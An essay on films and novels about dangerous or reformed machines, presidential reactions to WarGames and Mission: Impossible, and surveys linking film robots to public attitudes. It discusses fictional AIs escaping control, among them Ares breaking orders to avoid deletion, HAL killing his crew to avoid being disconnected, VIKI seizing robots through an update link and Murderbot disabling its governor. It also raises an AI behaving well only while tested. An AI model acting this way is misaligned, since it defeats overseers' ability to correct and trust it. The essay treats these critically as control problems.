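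Nobody in the film can reprogram the Giant, and the army's weapons barely scratch it, so everyone's safety depends on its decision to override its own reflexes. The army makes matters worse by attacking, because attacks trigger those reflexes. This gives people a reason to treat a powerful machine gently, but it suggests very little that engineers could do. Luck also plays a part. The dent in the Giant's head may have disabled whatever orders it arrived with, much as the lightning frees the robot in *Short Circuit*, and no one could plan to make a weapon safe through such an accident.

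*Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), which Cameron produced, is a direct sequel to *Terminator 2* and opens by undoing that film's happy ending. Another T-800, which Skynet sent back before Sarah and John prevented its creation, shoots John dead in 1998. With its mission complete and no Skynet left to give it another, the machine takes the name Carl. He settles down with a woman and her young son, whom he has protected from her violent husband, and starts a curtain business. Raising the boy makes Carl understand what he took from Sarah. He sends her anonymous messages saying where new terminators will arrive, and later dies fighting beside her.

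Carl repents in a way that no machine in *Terminator 2* does. He is the same unit that killed John, nobody alters his programming, and he comes to regret the murder by himself. His story is still bleak as a lesson in control, because he becomes decent only after he has carried out his orders in full, too late to help John. His change of heart also doesn't protect humanity from AI in general. In the film's future, people build a different military AI, Legion, which devastates the world much as Skynet did, and nobody reforms it.

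In *Tron: Ares* (2025), Ares changes while his orders are still in force. Julian Dillinger, who heads a technology company, creates him as a security program and prints him a body in the real world, hoping to sell the military expendable soldiers like him. The printed bodies crumble after 29 minutes. Dillinger sends Ares after Eve Kim, the head of a rival firm, who has found code that would make the bodies permanent. But Ares has grown curious about human life, and he offers to protect Kim if she helps him get the code. His deputy, Athena, continues the mission. Dillinger has told her to succeed by any means necessary, so she kills his own mother for getting in the way.

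In this plot the obedient machine is the dangerous one. Athena does exactly what Dillinger asks, and his mistake is to give an order without limits, much as John Connor does when he sets the T-800 on two strangers. But Ares isn't very reassuring either, since he wants to live longer than 29 minutes and manages it by breaking his orders. An engineer would be alarmed to find that a program had escaped its controls to avoid being deleted, however charming it was. The film can present Ares's escape as a good thing because viewers have watched him spare Eve and can see that he means well.

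### A machine wrongly accused: The Creator

The robots in Gareth Edwards's *The Creator* (2023) don't need to reform. A nuclear explosion has destroyed Los Angeles, and the American government blames AI, bans it and goes to war with New Asia, a region where people and robots live together. Joshua, an American soldier, goes there to find and destroy a powerful new weapon. The weapon is a robot in the form of a small girl, whom he calls Alphie and ends up protecting. A robot commander tells him that a human coding error caused the explosion and that the Americans then blamed the machines.

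Joshua's opinion of the robots changes over the film, and the audience's changes with it. In the story, people never had a hostile AI to control, and their effort to exterminate it is the real crime. Someone who took the story as a guide to life would conclude that fear of AI is a kind of prejudice that governments can exploit.

The coding error deserves more attention than the film gives it. It clears the robots of malice, but if a mistake in a program can set off a nuclear warhead over a city, it is dangerous to trust software with warheads. AI risk includes accidents of this kind as well as rebellions, so much of the danger remains.

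Alphie is also more frightening than she looks, because she can switch machines on and off from a distance and her power will grow as she does. That would be a good reason to worry about a machine whose intentions nobody knew. But Edwards makes her a trusting child who wants people to be free, so few viewers will want anyone to lock her up. Real AI developers can't simply decide, as a filmmaker can, that a system means well.

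### One good robot against a bad system: I, Robot

Alex Proyas's *I, Robot* (2004) borrows its title and its rules from Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories around 1940 because he was tired of stories in which robots turned on their makers. Three Laws govern every robot. First, a robot must not harm a human or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. Second, it must obey humans unless this breaks the First Law. Third, it must protect itself unless this breaks either of the other two.

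In the film *I, Robot* (2004), Detective Del Spooner suspects a robot called Sonny of murdering Alfred Lanning, the scientist who wrote the Three Laws of Robotics. Sonny did kill him, but only because Lanning made him promise to. Lanning was effectively a prisoner of VIKI, the robot manufacturer's central computer, and he could send a message only by dying. VIKI has seen people start wars and poison their planet, and she concludes that the First Law requires her to protect humanity from itself, even if she has to imprison everyone and kill those who resist. She takes command of the newest robots through the link that delivers their software updates.

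The Laws were supposed to make robots safe, but they led VIKI to cause the catastrophe. Sonny can refuse to join her because Lanning built him with a second system that lets him set the Laws aside. He admits her plan is logical but finds it heartless, and he helps Spooner destroy her.

As with the T-800 and Skynet, the friendly robot doesn't make the larger system safer, and people have to destroy VIKI. For designers of real machines, the most practical lesson in *I, Robot* is the danger of updating every robot through a single connection, which lets VIKI seize all the new robots at once. Older robots without that connection try to defend people. A designer could leave out the connection, but nobody knows how to give a robot Sonny's sense that something is heartless.

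Asimov had already used VIKI's reasoning in his story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), but reached a very different verdict. The computers that manage the world's economy extend the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole, and quietly take charge. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin realises that humans no longer control their future, and she thinks this may be wonderful. Her optimism is easier to share than VIKI's would be, because the computers harm a few careers and start no wars. But people have lost control as completely as in the film, and whether that is a disaster depends on how kindly the machines treat them.

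### Two novelists on control: HAL and Murderbot

Clarke treated HAL's killings as an engineering problem. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL is the computer that runs the spaceship *Discovery* on its way to the outer planets, and he kills every astronaut but one. Stanley Kubrick's film leaves HAL's motives rather mysterious. Clarke's novel of the same year explains them, and *2010: Odyssey Two* makes the explanation central to its plot. Nine years after the killings, HAL's teacher, Dr Chandra, travels to the abandoned ship, switches HAL back on and works out what went wrong.

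HAL's basic purpose was to process information without distorting or hiding it. Officials in Washington then ordered him to hide the real aim of the mission from the two astronauts who were awake. He couldn't do both, and the strain led him to make mistakes. The astronauts decided to disconnect him, but he believed the mission would fail without him. If the crew were dead, he would have nobody to lie to and could finish the mission alone. Every step follows from instructions people gave him and requires no hatred or ambition.

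HAL gets a second chance when the new crew has to leave Jupiter in a hurry and needs *Discovery*'s engines. He must run them, then stay behind. Several of the crew don't trust him, so they secretly fit a device that can cut off his power. In Peter Hyams's film of the book, *2010* (1984), Chandra at first hides the danger from HAL, which repeats the mistake that caused the murders. Chandra finally admits that *Discovery* may be destroyed. HAL thanks him for telling the truth and completes the launch.

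Of these stories, this one gives the most hope that an AI can be repaired. HAL had a fault, an expert found it, and afterwards HAL behaves well even when it ends his existence. But the repair has unusual advantages. Chandra knows HAL better than anyone alive, and he has plenty of time to work on him now that the killings are over. According to the diagnosis, much of the blame also lies with secretive officials, and Chandra can't change how they behave. The crew's hidden switch seems reasonable, since they have only Chandra's word that he has found the whole problem.

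The narrator of Martha Wells's *All Systems Red* (2017), the first Murderbot book, is a security unit made of machine parts and cloned human tissue. A company owns it and rents it out to guard expeditions. Such units contain a governor module that punishes them if they disobey, but the narrator secretly disabled its own before the story begins. It could now kill everyone it is supposed to protect, but it spends its free time watching soap operas and does just enough work to avoid notice. It is painfully shy and slightly appalled to find that it cares about its latest clients, a group of scientists.

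It calls itself Murderbot because it believes that it once killed 57 people at a mine, although the company has wiped most of the memory. It disabled the module so that nothing could make it kill like that again. In the second book, *Artificial Condition* (2018), it investigates and learns that malware from a rival operation caused the massacre. Murderbot nearly loses control again in *All Systems Red*, where the villains plug override modules into other companies' security units to make them attack their own clients. Murderbot shoots itself to protect the scientists when one of these modules begins to take it over.

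Clarke's crew want a way to switch the machine off, while Wells shows what can happen when the wrong people get hold of the controls. A governor module makes a security unit obey its owner, but someone who breaks in can use an override to make it obey them instead. Murderbot, the narrator, is safer without the module because it happens to be decent. The books are also about slavery. Murderbot is plainly a person, and the company owns it, so readers have a moral reason to want it free, whatever the risk. People who think present-day AI systems have no inner life wouldn't see the same reason to free them.

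A first-person novel can also settle whether a machine has a conscience, which *Terminator 2* leaves open. Readers follow Murderbot's thoughts from the first page and soon know that it means no harm. Chris and Paul Weitz's television series *Murderbot* (2025) keeps some of this access to its thoughts by having Alexander Skarsgård speak them aloud.

The scientists have no such access. Some of them are frightened when they find out about the disabled module, and they have to judge the guard by its conduct alone. They point out that it could have killed them at any time and has instead saved their lives. This is good evidence because the guard thought nobody knew it was free. The same conduct would be weaker evidence about an AI that knew its makers were testing it, because it could have a reason to behave well until the test was over.

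## WarGames, Mission: Impossible and two presidents

Two US presidents each reportedly watched a film about a dangerous AI while at Camp David, their country retreat, and later signed a policy on computers. Their reactions are easier to trace than most viewers' because presidents have aides, biographers and an official log. Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* (1983), in which the machine learns to leave the world in peace, and Joe Biden saw *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), in which it stays hostile.

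### A computer that learns it can't win

In *WarGames*, the American military learns from a drill that many of its missile officers won't turn their launch keys, so it gives the job to a computer. David Lightman, a teenager played by Matthew Broderick, connects to the computer by mistake while looking for new video games over the telephone line. It offers him a game called Global Thermonuclear War, and he chooses to play the Soviets. The computer can't tell the game from reality. It carries on after he hangs up, shows the generals a Soviet attack that isn't happening, and finally tries to crack the launch codes and fire the missiles itself.

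David and the scientist who built the machine get it to play noughts and crosses against itself, and every game is a draw. It then runs through all the nuclear wars it can devise, finds no winner and gives up. It concludes, "The only winning move is not to play," which The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* calls the film's most memorable line.

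The computer in *WarGames* gives up war only because it can't find a way to win, so its redemption, if it is one, is cold. The T-800 in *Terminator 2* at least asks why it shouldn't kill people. The *WarGames* computer never learns that people matter, and it might well have launched the missiles if it had found a way to win.

The film contains two warnings, one about outsiders breaking into military computers and one about letting a machine decide. The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had expert support for both. Lasker told MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that he consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the military. Ware assured him that an outsider could get into the computers of NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America,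 because staff left connections open so they could work from home at weekends. General James Hartinger, who ran NORAD, told the writers that the Defense Department kept pressing him to take humans out of the loop to save time, and that he slept well knowing he was in charge.

### From Camp David to a directive

The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the best-known version of what followed in his book *Dark Territory* (2016). In the extract that Barnes & Noble publishes, Reagan describes the film's plot at a White House meeting, then asks General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. A week later, Vessey tells Reagan that the problem is much worse than he thinks. Memos, working groups and studies follow, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signs National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on the security of government computers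 and communications.

The official log, the Reagan Library's *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), confirms that the president and Nancy Reagan watched *WarGames* on Saturday 4 June, the day after it opened. Lasker, who had known the Reagans since he was a boy, when they came to his parents' dinner parties, arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan's office. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room, told MEL Magazine that everybody was quiet at the end until Nancy Reagan asked whether it could really happen. The president's doctor answered that it could and that he had done it himself, referring to the scene in which David gets a free call from a payphone with the ring pull from a drinks can.

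There is good evidence that Reagan also retold the plot. Lou Cannon, who covered him for the *Washington Post*, described it in the Los Angeles Times' *The Reagan Presidency* (1991), long before Kaplan's book. Reagan was reading to Democratic congressmen from cue cards about arms control when he put the cards down, asked if anyone had seen *WarGames*, and began telling them the plot. He said he didn't understand computers very well, but the young man obviously did: "He had tied into NORAD!"

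The question to Vessey is harder to confirm. Cannon's account doesn't include it, and later accounts take it from Kaplan. In an article quoted in The Loop's *‘WarGames’ and cybersecurity’s debt to a hollywood hack* (2016), Kaplan says he drew on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library. Those are respectable sources, but the participants were presumably recalling a conversation from about thirty years earlier.

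Cannon and Kaplan also disagree on the date of the retelling, which Cannon puts on the Monday, two days after the film, and Kaplan on Wednesday 8 June. The log has no arms-control meeting on the Monday, but it lists one with members of Congress on the Tuesday and one with congressional leaders on the Wednesday. Wednesday fits Kaplan's version, since Reagan's *Diary Entry* for 8 June (1983) places the Joint Chiefs in the White House Rose Garden that day. Reagan may have told the story twice.

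Reagan wrote nothing about the film in his diary on either occasion. This is only weak evidence against the story, because his *Diary Entry* for the weekend of the screening (1983) is mostly about horse riding, the weather and cooking steak on hot coals. But he did sometimes write about films that struck him. Gizmodo Australia quotes his entry from that October on *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas.

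### What was already under way

The government had a policy of this kind before *WarGames*. PD-24, a presidential directive of November 1977, covered the protection of telecommunications, and NSDD-145 later replaced it. Ware's warnings were older still. Kaplan told Knowledge at Wharton that Reagan saw the film fifteen years after Ware's paper on the danger.

Surviving papers show officials revising PD-24 soon after the film. According to a routing sheet attached to a draft in the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a member of the National Security Council staff set up a small group to rewrite the directive. The group first met on 29 August 1983, twelve weeks after the screening, to consider a draft by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. An official noted that the new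 draft significantly changed the directive's scope by adding computers.

These papers fit Kaplan's account but do not prove it. The addition of computers is what one would expect if Vessey's staff had spent the summer looking into Reagan's question, but also if an agency had wanted more power at a time when every department was buying computers. The CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24* goes through the draft clause by clause and deals mostly with the new powers of the NSA's director, some of which would weaken the CIA. Real hackers were also in the news that summer, when the press reported that a group of Milwaukee teenagers, the 414s, had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory.

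The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), is mainly about foreign spies, though it also names terrorists and criminals. The public version, from which officials removed one passage, does not mention the film. Reagan's interest probably sped up the work and may have extended it to computers. Even if he had not watched the film that Saturday, it seems unlikely that he would have left the existing policy on telephones and cables unchanged for the rest of the decade.

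Congress had its own reasons to act. In testimony on NSDD-145, the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, cited an April 1984 House subcommittee report on computer security and privacy. But *WarGames* reached Congress too. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees watched clips from it at hearings on the first federal laws against hacking, and that somebody there described it as realistic. This influence differed from the film's effect on Reagan, which led him to ask a question, because it gave a room full of legislators the same picture of an unfamiliar crime. Kaplan was not the first to argue that the film had affected policy. *Please Read the Article* (2016), a post on the SIGCIS mailing list for historians of computing, objected that his article closely resembled the work of Stephanie Ricker Schulte, a communication scholar.

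Congress later cut the directive back by passing a bill from Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, to keep the NSA from supervising civilian computers. MEL Magazine claims that the committee Reagan set up to run the policy never came into being. The Systems Security Steering Group, which sat above that committee, did operate, and it issued its *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) under the same directive.

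### The peaceful ending or the security hole

Reagan's reported reactions concern the danger in the film. In front of the congressmen, he was excited that a boy had got into NORAD. Kaplan takes Reagan's question to Vessey to be whether someone could break into the military's most sensitive computers, and Vessey's answer and the directive both deal with that. Cannon mentions the computer's lesson that nobody can win a nuclear war only in his own summary of the film, and doesn't report Reagan saying anything about it.

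Weinberg remembers a different worry of Reagan's, that missiles could be launched by accident. He wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that this possibility stayed with Reagan after *WarGames*, the only film he knew to have affected Reagan's thinking as president. He thought the film reinforced Reagan's views rather than changing them. In MEL Magazine, he flatly denied that films influenced Reagan's policy towards the Soviet Union. Both statements can be true if the film sharpened a fear Reagan already had without changing his policy.

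Reagan had certainly had that fear for years. *Lou Cannon on Ronald Reagan* identifies a visit to NORAD's headquarters in July 1979 as the turning point, after which his worries about nuclear war came together. He had also announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for missile defence, a few months before he saw the film. So when he watched a teenager break into NORAD on screen, he had already toured the place and already dreaded nuclear war.

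Only one of the film's two warnings, the one about intruders, clearly reached policy. NSDD-145 has rules for keeping people out of computers but none about how much authority to give a computer, which is the part of the plot closest to AI risk. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, says that after *WarGames* both superpowers took more of their systems offline and put more humans in the loop. He may be right, but the directive's public text doesn't require a human in the loop.

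### Biden and the Entity

On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI, Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press report that he had watched the new *Mission: Impossible* film one weekend with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. The film's villain is the Entity, a sentient AI that has escaped human control and kills a submarine's crew in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden hadn't been concerned about AI before, he "saw plenty more to worry about".

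Reed was speaking lightly about a man who was already worried. Two days later, a second article in Fortune stated that the film had helped inspire the order, which is more than Reed had claimed.

Biden had many other reasons to act. The version of the report in SHOOTonline describes months of meetings before the order. His science advisers and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings, and he questioned technology executives and civil society groups. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. In May 2023, before the film came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public warning that AI might cause human extinction. Tech.co's *White House Gets “Aggressive” on AI With First Executive Order* notes that Britain was also about to hold an international summit on AI safety.

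The Entity's voice cloning may have made the film seem less far-fetched to Biden. At one point the Entity imitates a colleague of the hero, Ethan Hunt, over the radio to send him the wrong way. Voice cloning is a small part of its threat, but by 2023 it was the part closest to what real software could do.

Most of the order dealt with less dramatic problems than the Entity. The Markup (2023) lists privacy, fraud and cybersecurity among the order's aims. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) explains that it required developers of large AI systems to share their safety tests with the government. However, one clause covered powerful models that could evade human control by deception. That clause could have come from the film, but researchers had been describing the same danger for years, and the officials who drafted the order had been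 listening to them.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, so it lasted less than fifteen months. The Entity may have added to Biden's concern, but that did not protect the policy from a successor with different priorities.

*Dead Reckoning*, the film Biden saw, ends with the Entity still at large. In the sequel, *The Final Reckoning* (2025), it tries to seize the world's nuclear weapons, and Hunt's team traps it without teaching it anything. Reagan had watched a machine call off a nuclear war by itself, yet both men reportedly came away with the same sort of concern. This is what we would expect if viewers remember the danger however the story ends. But the evidence is only two men and two very different films, and in each case somebody else chose which of the president's reactions to report.

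### What one viewer can tell us about the public

Reagan's case is good evidence that a film about a dangerous computer can influence policy. It doesn't show how often this happens, or whether a typical viewer comes away more worried or less. We can't observe what Reagan would have done if he had watched something else that evening, and nobody asked either president about the risks of computers before and after he watched the film.

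Presidents are also unusual viewers. If Kaplan is right, Reagan could ask the country's most senior officer whether the plot was possible and have an answer within a week. Vessey's expert advice may have done more than the film to persuade him. A teenager who wondered the same thing after seeing *WarGames* had nobody at the Pentagon to ask, and might have worried for years or forgotten about it within days.

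People also remember the viewings that seemed to influence policy. Cannon counts 183 weekends at Camp David during Reagan's presidency, usually with two films each, and hardly any of those films are linked to a story about policy. The Reagan Library's list includes one film with a reformed robot, *Short Circuit*, which he watched on 7 June 1986. There seems to be no record of it changing his view of robots.

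## Surveys of the film robots people remember

Surveys can record the reactions of ordinary viewers, which, unlike those of Reagan and Biden, would otherwise go unrecorded. Three studies published between 2011 and 2020 asked people which robot films they had seen or which fictional robots they remembered, and compared the answers with their attitudes to real robots.

All three surveys came out before ChatGPT, so they are historical evidence. The real robots people knew then were mostly vacuum cleaners and toys, and few people had held a proper conversation with a machine. None of the surveys reports a result on AI risk.

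### Films seen and attitudes to robots

*Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (Riek, Adams and Robinson, 2011) surveyed 287 people, who ticked the films they had seen on a list of twelve. In June 2010, 132 of them answered at a Secret Cinema event in London. People buy tickets to these events without knowing the film, come in costume, and explore a warehouse full of its sets and characters before the screening. The film was *Blade Runner*, and participants filled in the questionnaire just before they entered a room containing a real robot that copied people's facial expressions. The other 155 answered online later that year. The largest national groups were British (39%) and American (24%).

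Everyone also completed the Negative Attitudes Toward Robots Scale. This version has 11 statements, each rated from one to five, about dealing with robots, robots with emotions and the social influence of robots. A low total means a positive attitude. People who had seen more of the films tended to have lower scores (r = −.281). If we split the sample in half by films seen, a correlation of that size means that about 59% of those who had seen more would be in the half with more positive attitudes, compared with about 41% of the others.

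Riek and colleagues then tested each film while holding the other eleven constant. Three had a significant positive link with attitudes: *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*. These links were weak (r = .12 or .13) and may be due to chance. Testing twelve films gives a nearly 50% probability of finding at least one link where none exists. Riek and colleagues say they corrected for this, but the printed figures match uncorrected ones, and none of the three links would be significant after a standard correction for twelve tests.

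*Terminator* was also on the list, among the films with a negative portrayal, and had no significant link with attitudes. *Short Circuit*, the only film on the positive list in which a weapon stops wanting to kill, had none either. The two categories are rather crude for studying redeemed machines. *I, Robot*, in which Sonny helps to save everyone, and *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, about a robot boy who longs for his mother's love, both count as negative.

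### Older adults and the robots they could name

Engineers hope that robots will help older people at home, for example by fetching water or reminding them to take their pills. Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, therefore surveyed 379 older adults, with an average age of 66. According to *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, a press release from the researchers' university, Penn State, the participants were between 60 and 86. They listed up to three films they remembered watching that featured a robot, then described their opinions of and feelings towards those robots.

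People who recalled more robots were less anxious about robots. Those who remembered humanlike robots, or robots they felt sorry for, also had more positive attitudes. Everyone named at least one film: 160 people named one, 129 named two and 90 named three. The finding therefore compares people who could think of two or three robot films with people who could think of one, and can't show how either group differs from people who remember no film robots.

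Sundar and colleagues analysed the answers with a structural equation model, which estimates several links at once. The researcher first draws a diagram with an arrow from each supposed cause to its effect. Here, the arrows run from recall to anxiety, and from anxiety to how useful and easy to operate a robot seems and whether the person would want one. Software then estimates the strength of each link and checks how well the whole diagram reproduces the correlations in the data.

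As an example with invented numbers, suppose each extra film a person recalls is associated with 0.2 points less anxiety, and each point less anxiety is associated with 0.5 points more willingness to use a robot. The indirect effect, through anxiety, is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 points more willingness per film. The total effect also includes any link between recall and willingness that doesn't involve anxiety.

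The word "effect" is misleading here because the model's causal arrows are assumptions. Everyone answered a single survey, and a model with the arrow between recall and anxiety reversed might fit the data just as well. The survey therefore can't establish Waddell's claim, quoted by Penn State, that recalling more portrayals "actually led to" more positive attitudes.

### Sympathy for characters and trust in a real robot

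Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, partly repeated this survey for *Optimus Primed* with 410 American adults of all ages, chosen to resemble the national population. She first asked open questions about what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works. Participants then named up to nine robot characters, three each from print, screen and interactive media such as video games, and rated how good each was and how much sympathy they felt for it. Finally, they watched a manufacturer's video of a real humanoid robot, introduced as Ray, and said what they thought of the robot.

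Banks used text-analysis software to find words that often occurred together in the open answers. She grouped the 25 keywords it picked out into six ideas, then coded whether each person had mentioned each idea. The most common were how robots compare with humans (79% of people), the tasks robots perform (77.6%) and their programming (71.5%). Fewer people mentioned a robot's body, its computer or the commands it follows.

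The 25 keywords include "vacuum" and "assembly" (from assembly lines), but none refers to violence, danger or rebellion. This is some evidence against the idea that violent films make people think of robots as violent. However, Banks didn't ask whether robots were dangerous, and few people would mention crashes if asked how a car works.

The robots people remembered were largely unrelated to how they pictured real ones. Neither the number of characters they named nor their ratings of those characters predicted which ideas they mentioned. The number of characters also didn't predict their opinion of Ray, which conflicts with Sundar and colleagues' finding that people with better recall were less anxious.

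But the conflict is weaker than it looks, because the results on the number of characters seem to come from only about 49 people. The statistics *Optimus Primed* reports for those two calculations imply a group of that size. Its average total of 6.63 robots also can't be the average for the whole sample, because the whole sample's averages for screen, print, interactive media and actual robots add up to about 3.5. The lowest total is four, so the software probably dropped everyone who left any of those four categories blank. With 49 people, even a correlation as strong as the one Riek and colleagues found would barely be statistically significant.

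The results on sympathy used nearly the whole sample. Banks used canonical correlation, which finds the combination of character ratings that best matches a combination of opinions about Ray. People who had felt more sympathy for the characters they named, and rated them higher on goodness, were more likely to trust Ray, to think he could have feelings and to accept a hypothetical invitation to work with him on a project. Sympathy mattered more than goodness, with a weight of 0.790 in the combination compared with 0.300.

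The link was weak, with the two mixtures sharing 7% of their variation. A new sample would probably show a smaller figure, because the method selects the mixtures that match best in this sample. Some people also rate everything generously, which alone would link sympathy for WALL-E with trust in Ray.

Banks suggests that people use their sympathy for characters as a rule of thumb for judging real robots, separately from what they know about how robots work. Someone could know that Ray runs on a program and still warm to him because of R2-D2. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit priming, since participants had thought about their favourite robots only minutes before they met Ray. Without the questions about characters, they might not have thought of films. Pintér's (2026) review of research on science fiction and AI, *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, describes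 an Italian survey in which only 14.9% of 422 young people mentioned "film" when they wrote down what the word "robot" brought to mind.

### Where the results agree

| | Riek and colleagues | Sundar and colleagues | *Optimus Primed* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 287 people, at a London film event and online | 379 people aged 60 to 86 | 410 US adults |
| Measure of exposure | Films seen, from a list of twelve | Films recalled, up to three | Characters recalled, up to nine |
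| Main outcomes | Negative attitudes to robots | Anxiety, perceived usefulness and ease of use, willingness to use a robot | Trust in one real robot, views of its mind, willingness to work with it |
| People with more exposure | More positive attitudes | Less anxiety | No significant difference, apparently among about 49 people |
| People with more sympathy for characters | Not measured | More positive attitudes | Slightly more trust and willingness |

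Sympathy is the most consistent predictor. Two surveys with different samples and outcome measures found that people who felt for fictional robots viewed real ones more favourably. The number of films or characters is a less reliable predictor. Banks suggests that age, or the inclusion of games and books as well as films, may explain why her result differs from that of Sundar and colleagues. The small number of usable cases in her calculation seems at least as likely an explanation.

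None of these surveys seems to have been repeated directly since 2021, though a small conference paper would be easy to miss. Researchers have mostly turned to AI instead. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether watching science fiction predicted attitudes to AI in a national US sample. Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked a convenience sample of 121 people about real AI and its portrayal in fiction. Neither study can show whether Sundar's result would hold for a new group of older adults.

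### Whether hostile robots reassure people

*The Terminator* was among the films that Sundar's participants recalled most often, and Waddell said that remembering more robots went with positive attitudes "regardless of the robot's characteristics". This could mean that even killer robots in films make people less afraid of real ones. Psychologists have found that people often come to like things simply by encountering them repeatedly, which they call the mere exposure effect. Riek and colleagues also see their result as support for the idea that contact with a group reduces prejudice against it. Someone who has watched dozens of film robots may find a new robot less strange, even if several of those in the films were hostile.

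But the surveys don't show that hostile robots have this effect. The films on Penn State's list of the most recalled include many friendly robots. *Star Wars* has C-3PO and R2-D2, *Forbidden Planet* has the obliging Robby, *I, Robot* has Sonny, and *Transformers* has a team of heroic robots as well as a team of villains. People who named three films had therefore probably remembered at least one likeable machine, which could account for their lower anxiety. To test the claim, researchers would have to look at people who named only hostile robots, and Penn State reports no such comparison.

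The film-by-film analysis by Riek and colleagues is the closest thing to a test of whether hostile film robots reassure people. If they did, people who had seen *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* should have had more positive attitudes than people who hadn't, but their attitudes were not significantly more positive. Only films with friendly robots showed any sign of a link between viewing and attitudes.

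Participants' existing interest in technology could explain the whole pattern, a common problem with such surveys. Riek and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is a greater concern in their sample because nearly half of the participants had paid to spend an evening on a *Blade Runner* set. The researchers also didn't know how recently or how often participants had seen a film, or whether they had watched it to the end.

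With older adults, memory may also be part of the explanation. A man of 62 who uses computers every day may find it easier to list three films than a woman of 84 whose memory is failing. He may also be less anxious about operating a robot, for reasons unrelated to films. Sundar and colleagues could check this by asking people to recall three westerns as well. If people who remembered more westerns were also less afraid of robots, the finding about robot films would need no special explanation.

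The results also depend on what researchers ask. In a 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans, which Pintér summarises, people who watched more science fiction were somewhat more afraid of autonomous robots and AI.

### Which Terminator people mean

The Terminator would be hard to classify even in a survey that separated hostile robots from friendly ones, because he is both. Someone who writes "the Terminator" may mean the killer from 1984, the protector from 1991, or the series or Schwarzenegger's image in general, without having a particular film in mind. The participants in Sundar's survey were mostly in their thirties or forties when *Terminator 2* came out, so they had plenty of time to see both films.

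Neither survey separates the hostile Terminator of the first film from the heroic one of the second. Riek and colleagues' checklist has a single entry, *Terminator*, which they class as negative even for someone who knew only the second film and loved its hero. Penn State gives the Terminator as an example of a threatening robot but doesn't specify the film. Green's news report on the survey, *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds*, dates the film to 1984. That is a natural reading of the title, but people often use the same title for the sequel.

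If people who tick *Terminator* remember different robots, opposite effects could cancel out. Of 100 people who tick it, half might remember the killer and be a little more anxious about robots than they would otherwise have been, while the other half remember the protector and are a little less anxious. Their average anxiety would then be the same as that of people who had seen neither film, and a researcher would conclude that the Terminator makes no difference. Riek and colleagues may have found no link for this reason, or because the films had no effect on attitudes.

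Banks came closest to separating the two Terminators, because her participants rated each character. Those who called their Terminator good and felt sorry for him were presumably thinking of the 1991 one. *Optimus Primed* lists the Terminator among the characters that most often received the highest sympathy ratings, along with two other dangerous machines that turn out well, Johnny 5 from *Short Circuit* and the Iron Giant. So at least some people remember him with affection. But the list also includes Ultron, a Marvel villain who tries to wipe out humanity, so sympathy alone doesn't prove that a participant meant the 1991 protector.

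The paper averages each person's ratings over all the characters they named, so it can't show whether people who remembered a kind Terminator trusted Ray more than people who remembered a murderous one. Its data are public, so anyone could compare the two groups, though too few people may have named the Terminator to give a firm answer. A new survey could ask people what the robot they named does in the story. None of these studies appears to have asked this, so none isolates the effect of the redemption arc.

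### Why a household robot is a poor guide to AI risk

The surveys by Banks and by Sundar and colleagues are about using a robot or working beside one. Respondents will think about whether the robot would be creepy, hard to use or likely to break things. Most of the systems that people fear could escape control have no body and could affect people who never chose to use them.

Older adults seem to make this distinction. Some of the same researchers interviewed 45 people aged 65 to 95 at a senior citizens' centre in Pennsylvania. Penn State's *Senior citizens may accept robot helpers, but fear robot masters* reports that they were most comfortable with robots as helpers and butlers. They were much less keen on robots that make their own decisions, and they worried about losing control over society to robots. The group was small, but even if remembering C-3PO made an older person less nervous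 about a robot butler, the fear of losing control could remain.

The attitude scale that Riek and colleagues used is a little more relevant to AI risk, because some of its statements concern robots' influence on society. However, the paper reports only the total score. Film fans could have scored better overall because they were happier to talk to a robot, while being just as worried as everyone else about robots' effect on society.

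Warmer feelings might even make some people more likely to believe in AI risk. In *Optimus Primed*, people with more sympathy for fictional robots were also more likely to think that Ray could have feelings. A machine with feelings might have wishes of its own, which would make it easier to imagine the machine refusing an order. This is speculation, since Banks did not ask about takeover, but a viewer who came to love the T-800 could trust real robots more and, for the same reason, find it easier to believe that a machine like Skynet could turn on people.

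## Experiments that show people a robot story

Unlike these surveys, an experiment can show whether a story changes attitudes to robots, because the researchers choose who is given the story. Few researchers have tried this. Their stories mostly featured harmless robots, they mostly asked whether people felt comfortable with a robot or wanted one, and their groups were too small to detect a modest change of opinion.

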